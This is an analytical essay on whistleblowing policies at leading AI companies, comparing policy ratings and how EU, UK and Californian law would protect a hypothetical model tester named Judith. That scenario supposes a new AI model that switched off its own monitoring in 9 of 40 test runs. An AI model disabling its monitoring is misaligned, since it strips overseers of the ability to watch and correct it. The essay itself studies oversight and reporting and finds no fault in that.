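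AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with being the first to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is a little generous, since SB 53 was due to take effect two weeks later. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun revising its own policy before it received AIWI's criticism of the old version.

### Six companies compared

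| Company | Public policy | What staff can report | Who receives reports | Anonymity | Retaliation | Non-disparagement terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Misconduct and safety risks | Managers, HR, Legal, Compliance or a hotline | Yes, with two-way messages | Forbidden | Only in mutual agreements |
| Anthropic | In part | Breaches of its safety framework | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Yes, with two-way messages | Forbidden | Renounced for severance agreements in 2024 |
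| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct only | Breaches and, by its survey answers, safety risks | Several internal channels | No evidence of two-way messages | Forbidden | Exception for safety reports, by its survey answers |
| Meta | Summary only | Breaches; catastrophic risks under planned rules | Hotline; the Chief AI Officer and others under planned rules | Yes, under planned rules | Forbidden | Enforced against a former director |
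| xAI | No | Imminent threats to public safety, among others | Government agencies and an internal officer | No evidence of two-way messages | Forbidden, by its survey answers | Not disclosed |
| Mistral | No | "Potential issues or fraud concerns" | Not disclosed | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Microsoft is missing from the table because neither the Index nor AIWI's campaign assesses it. The Future of Life Institute mentions it only as one of several large companies that publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. OpenAI and Anthropic publish none, but figures for a company as large as Microsoft reveal little about its AI staff unless it reports on those staff separately.

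### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers dangers as well as breaches. An employee can report any good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, third parties or society, for example because the company has done too little about a known risk. The policy is broader than SB 53, which protects warnings of danger only when they come from certain staff and concern catastrophes. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company.

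OpenAI handles reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, differently from reports of safety concerns. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, appoints an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it sets no deadlines and promises no formal investigation. The Compliance team consults experts and may take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. Its task is to find out whether "the right decision makers" decided with enough information.

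Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model gives dangerous advice about medicines, and Compliance finds that the executives who approved the launch had read her test results. Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance can close the case without deciding whether the launch was safe. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this, since experts often disagree about safety and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule them. But this limit makes the reporting channel much more useful against a manager who hides a problem than against leaders who know about it and go ahead.

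OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation. Employers need some exception like this, but a company that punished a critic would most likely cite it. Staff may report to any public authority without telling OpenAI first. Outside the EU, the policy does not clearly cover people who have left the company.

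OpenAI's whistleblowing policy has an appendix for EU countries where the company has at least 50 employees. The appendix extends protection to everyone the Whistleblower Directive covers, including former employees and job applicants. It also says the law may protect an employee who goes to the press after reporting "internally and/or to a competent authority" without result, but under the Directive an internal report alone is not enough. An employee who relied on the appendix could therefore lose her statutory protection, although OpenAI would find it hard to justify punishing her for following its own guidance.

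AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy, and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight. But it found no right of appeal in the new policy, and no commitment to several things SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the whistleblower and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them in the policy. AIWI also warns that a company policy usually creates no enforceable rights in the US, where most employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

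### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's public document covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of its most capable models. A separate internal policy covers breaches of law and of other company rules. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when Anthropic published the document. Staff can also report anonymously through an outside service. In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

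The scope of this protection depends on the commitments in the framework, which Anthropic can change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is already at version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for weakening an earlier commitment to pause development if its models became too dangerous. An engineer who thinks the company should now pause can no longer report its failure to pause as a breach of that commitment. She would have to find another commitment that the company was breaking, or use the internal policy, whose details outsiders can't check.

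Anthropic says it will monitor compliance with its policy and carry out internal and external reviews. According to AIWI, no other leading AI company had publicly promised this. AIWI adds that Anthropic had earlier given the evaluation organisation METR some informal information on how much staff used the channel.

### The other companies

Google's code of conduct lists several ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, but the company has described the details of its whistleblowing policy mainly in a survey for the Future of Life Institute. The institute's Max Tegmark cited Google's openness about the policy as an improvement (Fortune, 2025). The survey answers help researchers compare companies, but an engineer choosing between job offers still can't read the policy itself.

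Meta gives its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy to staff and publishes only a summary. Its treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, has done more to shape its reputation. After she wrote a critical memoir, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops her from promoting it or disparaging the company. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she violated the non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An AI researcher at Meta who is deciding whether to speak out will probably have heard of the case, although it is not about AI safety.

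xAI has said that its employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. It provided more detail in late 2025 for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) but did not answer the 2026 survey. Mistral says only that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel.

### The Future of Life Institute's ratings

The institute scored the policies on 29 criteria drawn from international guidelines, the Whistleblower Directive and its own list of AI risks. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 10, and a company gets 0 where the institute has no information. The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The last column gives an expert panel's separate grade for governance as a whole.

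| Company | Policy quality, late 2025 | Policy quality, summer 2026 | Governance grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | C- |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | C |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.5 | F |

The three Chinese companies in the 2026 edition scored no higher than Mistral on policy quality. Alibaba Cloud scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.

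Small differences in these scores mean very little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI's policy explicitly offers it. Correcting that entry to 10 would raise OpenAI's total to about 5.6 and nearly close the gap with Anthropic. Meta's score rose sharply partly because it answered the survey in 2026, after being the only American company to refuse the year before. The low scores for running and checking the system are still hard to dismiss, because no company earned any points for measuring whether its system works, for independent audits, or for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation.

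The institute also examines reporting culture, meaning whether staff can raise safety concerns without fear and expect the company to act. It collects evidence on past disputes, non-disparagement agreements, leaks and safety-related resignations. Its benchmark includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff say they can speak up safely, and no credible retaliation case in the past two years. The panel considers culture together with the policies and the company's legal structure when it grades governance, and does not score it separately. Each expert decides how much weight to give culture.

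This evidence favours companies that attract little attention. The institute listed as incidents OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister and several employment disputes at Google, including one in which a British judge rejected all of the employee's claims. It found no incidents at Mistral or DeepSeek. Staff there may be content or afraid to talk, or fewer journalists may cover these companies.

### What staff know and whether they trust it

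AIWI has interviewed current and former staff and contractors of leading AI companies. According to AIWI's campaign page, a large share did not know or understand their employer's whistleblowing system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One person expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took the whistleblowing training, which would deter people from even learning the rules.

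These accounts help explain how a channel can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. AIWI publishes them without a sample size, and people who are unhappy with their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblower organisation. A newer survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University may provide better figures. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what they know about reporting channels and what stops them from speaking up. The survey records no IP addresses, to protect respondents, so AIWI checks that they are genuine partly with questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI does not plan to rank the companies.

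*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study's headline figure that 82% of AI workers keep quiet about safety because they fear for their reputations. The figure covers meetings, where most safety concerns first come up, but not formal channels. "AI workers" can also include many people outside the companies that build the most capable models.

There is more detailed evidence about whistleblowers in other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 people chosen at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The researchers spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and other sources.

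- At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, while money played a part in 27% of cases.
- Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four people received death threats.
- Half made their first report outside the organisation. By their last report, more than 80% had gone outside.
- Only 13% sought anonymity.

The figure for anonymity is the least reliable, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because people who stay anonymous rarely become famous. The sample also leaves out people who stayed silent and those whose reports achieved nothing, and it is mostly American. The finding that whistleblowers move from internal to external reporting is more believable, since other research has found the same pattern. AIWI also found it in six cases of named whistleblowers at AI and other technology companies, all of whom tried internal channels first.

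Beri and Baker recommend that governments set up an office for AI whistleblowers. It would accept anonymous reports, advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a breach, and pay whistleblowers a share of any resulting fine, perhaps 10 to 30% as in US financial regulation. Their own data support rewards less strongly than protection, since most of the whistleblowers in their sample came forward without any prospect of payment. But the sample cannot show how many others would have spoken up if offered money.

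Some whistleblower lawyers advise against using internal channels at all. AIWI cites figures from the US securities regulator in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. This figure alone doesn't show how risky internal reporting is, because about three quarters of the regulator's successful whistleblowers had also started internally, and a company can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. To judge the risk, an employee would need to know what share of all internal reporters suffer retaliation, which AI companies don't publish.

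### What publication can and cannot show

A published policy lets outsiders find weaknesses that a company might otherwise never notice or admit, such as the lack of deadlines for safety concerns in OpenAI's policy. Job applicants can also use it to compare employers, and dismissed employees can quote it. But it cannot show whether staff use the reporting channel, whether investigators dare to contradict executives, or what happens to a whistleblower a year later.

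Companies could answer some of these questions by publishing yearly figures on reports, outcomes and complaints of retaliation. None of the six companies in AIWI's campaign does so, whereas a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published whistleblowing statistics. If a company receives very few reports, employees may not trust its channel. AIWI cites research on nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer fines and lawsuits.

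A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how much can depend on what a policy leaves open. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as citing a "breach of trust", and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that it accused them of mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI has not published evidence for this accusation, and the researchers deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been a contact for independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni says the company told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch leads AIWI and writes as a critic of OpenAI.

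Even if the researchers' account is accurate, OpenAI's policy might not have protected them. It allows staff to go to public authorities, but an independent evaluator is not a public authority, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Their protection would then depend on what each researcher's job allowed them to share. Safety staff who work with outside evaluators every day need to know what they may share before they speak, and the published policy does not specify this.

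## The same report made from Paris, London and San Francisco

The European Commission sets no residence requirement for using the AI Office's whistleblower tool. As AIWI points out, an employee in California can use it but gets no EU protection against retaliation, such as dismissal. Many employees of the leading developers work in San Francisco or London.

People do report to foreign authorities without such protection. AIWI notes that the US securities regulator gave 20% of its whistleblower rewards in 2021 to people outside the US. The AI Office pays no rewards, so it has to attract foreign insiders through its confidentiality, expertise and power over the companies.

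### How far EU protection reaches

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has no article on where a whistleblower must work, so courts have to use the general rules on cross-border employment. The main rule is Article 8 of *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), known as Rome I, which lets the company and the employee choose which country's law governs their contract. But the employee keeps any protection that she could not sign away under the law that would apply without that choice, normally the law of the country where she habitually works. An engineer who works in Paris for an American company, under a contract governed by Californian law, therefore keeps her protection under French whistleblower law.

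Under Rome I, temporary work in another country doesn't change which law applies, and work abroad is temporary if the employee is due to return to her usual country afterwards. A San Francisco engineer on a six-month assignment in Paris probably remains under Californian law, even if she signs a new contract with the company's French subsidiary. Similarly, a Paris engineer on assignment in San Francisco keeps her French protection.

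Koivula and Koch write that the Directive protects people in the EU with non-EU contracts and people outside the EU with EU contracts, whatever their citizenship. Rome I supports their claim about people in the EU. Their claim about people outside it has weaker support, and they cite no ruling. An engineer in San Francisco whose contract is under French law could sue a French employer in France. If her employer is American, she would normally have to sue in California. Judges there do not apply Rome I and would decide under their own rules whether to apply the French statute.

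Where the employer is established matters less. The law firm Freshfields thinks that EU branches of non-EU companies fall outside the Directive, unless national law provides otherwise, because the text refers to a "legal entity". That is a reasonable reading of the duty to set up a reporting channel, but the ban on retaliation protects people whatever their employer's legal form. National laws can also differ on foreign companies. TELFA (2023), a network of law firms, reports that the Finnish law applies to foreign organisations that establish a subsidiary in Finland.

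The employee also needs a court that can order a remedy. Article 21 of the EU's Brussels I Recast Regulation (*Chapter II Jurisdiction*) lets her sue a non-EU employer in the member state where she habitually works. Lexgo's *Non-EU employers now more exposed to employment litigation* explains that this holds even if the company has no office in the EU and the contract names an American court. EAPIL's *Court of Justice of the EU on the Concept of Habitual Place of Work* (2021) describes a ruling that the habitual place of work is where the contract requires her to do the essential part of her job. A judgment is easiest to enforce against a local subsidiary. If she wins only against the American parent, she may need an American court to recognise the judgment before she can collect money.

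### Judith's report

Suppose Judith tests models for an American AI company that has signed the Code of Practice. In one test, a new model switched off its own monitoring in 9 of 40 runs. The company's Model Report describes the test but leaves out this result. Judith sends the result to the AI Office anonymously through the tool. Three weeks later the company identifies her as the source and dismisses her for leaking confidential information.

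The Code is voluntary, so an incomplete Model Report does not automatically breach the AI Act. But Article 53 of the Act requires providers to document a model's evaluation results, and Article 55 requires them to assess the model's risks. Judith therefore has reasonable grounds to believe she is reporting a breach.

**Paris.** Judith has a strong case. French law lists EU bodies among the authorities to which a whistleblower can report, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des lanceurs d'alerte* (2022). The law makes a retaliatory dismissal void, so she can ask for her job back. She only has to present facts suggesting that she made a protected report, and the company then has to justify its decision. The judge can also order the company to pay an advance on her legal costs, and on her living expenses if the report has seriously damaged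 her finances.

The company might argue that finding bad results was simply Judith's job. In *La protection des lanceurs d'alerte en France* (2026), the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, rejects that argument for compliance officers and others whose work is to identify risks. The Défenseur can certify that Judith is a whistleblower, which should help her in court. She may have to wait, since whistleblowers' complaints to the Défenseur rose from about 80 a year in 2017–2020 to more than 900 in 2025.

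**London.** The UK left the EU before the deadline for implementing the Directive and in 2021 had no plans to adopt it, according to Skadden's *Blowing the Whistle* (2021). Judith would rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act. These rules apply whichever country's law the contract names. The EU's rules on jurisdiction stopped applying in the UK at the end of 2020, but a British statute lets employees sue some foreign employers there, as the appeal tribunal explained in *Peder Prähl & Ors v Sebastian Lapinski* (The National Archives).

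The UK Act protects reports that someone has failed to comply with a legal obligation, including one under foreign law. Judith can therefore rely on a breach of the EU's AI Act. She must also reasonably believe that her report is in the public interest, which should be easy to show.

Sending the report to the AI Office is harder to justify. The UK Act readily protects reports to an employer and, on slightly stricter terms, to regulators on an official list. The AI Office does not appear to be on that list, so Judith has to meet the conditions for other recipients. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must have acted reasonably in the circumstances. She must also have told her employer already, or have had a good reason not to, such as a reasonable fear of retaliation. Her case is stronger because the AI Office is the regulator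 responsible for the rule, but no British court appears to have ruled on a report to the AI Office.

Judith would have been safer if she had told her manager first. In this respect UK law is better for safety researchers than many national laws under the Directive, because it can protect an employee who reports a fault in a meeting or an ordinary email, without any formal channel. The hotline provider Safecall notes in *How Does the EU Whistleblowing Directive Affect UK-Based Multinationals?* that the UK Act sets no deadlines for a company's response. The Act also does not presume that a dismissal after a report was retaliation. An employee who has not worked long enough to bring an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal has to prove that her report was the main reason for her dismissal. If she wins, compensation for her financial losses has no upper limit.

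In San Francisco, Judith has no clear protection for her report to Brussels. California's SB 53 does not cover reports to a foreign regulator. The state's general whistleblower law mentions government agencies without specifying whether foreign ones count, and no court appears to have settled the question. The law also protects only reports of breaches of American law.

Judith may also be able to report a breach of American law. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if the company also left the result out of a safety report it published in California, she could report that to the Attorney General. California law presumes retaliation if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, a rule that Ganz and Koch recommend elsewhere. But if she reports to both Brussels and the Attorney General, the company can try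 to prove that it would have dismissed her for the Brussels report alone.

AIWI suggests that some US insiders could also get protection through a separate procedure with the US securities regulator. But an omission from a document for the AI Office does not by itself show that the company misled investors.

### If the danger breaks no rule

Suppose instead that the company reports the result in full, meets every requirement and prepares to release the model. Judith still considers the model too dangerous and tells the AI Office.

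In Paris, Judith probably keeps her protection, because the French Parliament's *LOI n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (2022) also covers threats to the general interest. A model that disables its monitoring seems to be such a threat, though no French court appears to have decided a case like this. The law allows reports to EU bodies that are competent to collect information on breaches, so a company could argue that they are the wrong place to report a danger that breaks no law. She could avoid that argument by writing to the Défenseur des droits, who would direct her to the right authority.

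The UK Act covers information showing that someone's health or safety "is likely to be endangered", even if no one has broken a rule. In a case about legal obligations, the appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. On that reading, the Act would protect a warning that a model will probably injure hospital patients, but might not protect one about a small chance of losing control of AI.

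In San Francisco, Judith may now be better protected than she was when she reported a European breach, because SB 53 covers safety staff who warn of catastrophic risks. But she still has to send her warning to a manager or an American authority.

### If she goes to a journalist first

Suppose Judith takes the missing result to a newspaper before telling any authority. French law protects her on much the same conditions as the Directive. She has a good argument if the company is about to release the model, but a poor one if the model has been on sale for a year without incident. In one case, the Défenseur des droits accepted that publication was the only effective route, but the whistleblowers had already reported the problem and their employer had failed to act for years.

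If Judith had gone to the AI Office first, French law would have let her go public once a set deadline had passed without appropriate action. French law thus settles a point that the Directive leaves in doubt for reports to EU bodies. But people who report anonymously can't use this route, so someone in Paris who may want to talk to the press later has a strong reason to give the AI Office her name.

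In London, a tribunal would ask whether it was reasonable for Judith to go to a newspaper. She might qualify for protection if the failure was exceptionally serious, or if she reasonably expected retaliation for reporting it elsewhere. But the tribunal would probably ask why she had not gone to the AI Office, so the outcome is hard to predict.

Neither Californian law protects her. Ganz and Koch advise against adding such protection to US AI laws because they consider it unprecedented there. That claim is too strong, since in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights, although the law in that case covers only government employees.

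### If she is a contractor

French law protects contractors, subcontractors and their staff, all of whom the Assemblée nationale text lists, and bans ending a contract for services early as retaliation. But Article 8 of Rome I covers only employment contracts, so if Judith is self-employed and has agreed to Californian law, she cannot use it to regain French protection.

If everything else about the contract is French, including the client, Rome I still preserves the French rules that people cannot sign away. If the client is American, she could ask a French court to apply the whistleblower rules whatever law the contract names. Article 9 of Rome I allows this only for a narrow class of rules that are crucial to the public interest, and no court appears to have decided whether whistleblower protection is one of them. The rule that lets employees sue where they work does not cover her either,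 so a clause sending disputes to a San Francisco court may be valid. If the company controls her hours and methods, her best argument may be that she is really an employee.

The UK Act protects "workers", who include agency staff and many freelancers who do the work themselves. It generally excludes people who run their own business and serve the AI company as a client. SB 53 excludes contractors, but California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise, with exceptions for some professions. A contractor who works full-time in the company's safety team might therefore qualify, but she would first have to win a dispute about her status.

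### If she left under a non-disparagement agreement

Suppose Judith resigned, signed a promise never to criticise the company, and reported the missing result a month later. In Paris the promise cannot stop her report, because French law voids any term that limits a whistleblower's rights. French law also bans retaliation through the distribution of shares, and a court can impose a civil fine of up to €60,000 for an abusive lawsuit against her over the report. The company could argue that French law does not apply to her shares because they come from a separate contract with its American parent. A French court might well reject that argument, since she received the shares for her work.

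The UK Act likewise voids any part of an agreement, including a settlement, that would prevent a protected disclosure. As in France, the rest of the agreement can stay in force.

In California, SB 53 bars agreements that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) explains. The law does not mention former employees or protect reports to Brussels. Another Californian law stops companies from using exit agreements to hide unlawful acts in the workplace. Judith could try to rely on it, but it is unclear whether it covers an omission from a European safety document.

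| Situation | Paris | London | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the missing result to the AI Office | French whistleblower law: strong protection | UK Act: fairly good, if she meets the extra conditions | No clear protection; a parallel report to a US authority may qualify |
| Danger breaks no rule | French law on threats to the general interest: probably protected | UK Act: good for a likely danger to health or safety, weak for a remote one | SB 53: only safety staff, catastrophic risks and US recipients |
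| Goes to a journalist first | French law: only in an emergency or if authorities are not a safe or useful option | UK Act: possible, but hard to predict | None under either state law |
| Is a contractor | French law: good under a French contract, uncertain under a foreign one | UK Act: depends on whether she is a "worker" | Weak, unless a court treats her as an employee |
| Left under a non-disparagement agreement | French law: strong for the report, little for general criticism | UK Act: good for a protected report, little for general criticism | Uncertain for a report to the AI Office |

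### Staff on sponsored visas

Judith could also lose the right to stay in the United States if she is dismissed. Ganz and Koch note that a large proportion of the AI workforce are not US citizens, and that companies can use visa sponsorship to retaliate. They write that a dismissed worker's visa "will be revoked". This slightly overstates the problem, because workers on the common H-1B visa normally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. But a lawsuit over retaliation can take years and is much harder to pursue from abroad.

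Sponsored workers in London face a similar risk, since the Home Office usually shortens their permission to stay to about 60 days when their job ends. Holders of the EU Blue Card, a permit for highly qualified workers, get somewhat longer. A member state normally cannot withdraw the card for unemployment until they have been out of work for three months, or six if they have held the card for at least two years. For people on purely national permits, the rules depend on the country that issued the permit.

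A company can also put pressure on a sponsored employee without dismissing her, for example by letting her sponsorship lapse. The Directive's definition of retaliation includes omissions, so in Paris a lapse prompted by her report should count as retaliation. In London and San Francisco, she may have to argue that the company's failure to act was a punishment.

Fast temporary orders are therefore especially valuable to these employees. SB 53 lets a court suspend a dismissal, but only for people whose reports the statute protects. In the UK, Judith would have to apply for such an order within seven days of her dismissal, and the tribunal could order the company to keep paying her until the full hearing. It is unclear whether this would also preserve her visa.

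Ganz and Koch propose that the US let whistleblowers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported occurred. This would give them time to sue, but the condition is too strict. An engineer who made an honest and reasonable mistake could have a valid claim for retaliation and still have to leave the country before a court heard it. A better test would be whether she has a credible claim that the company punished her for a protected report.
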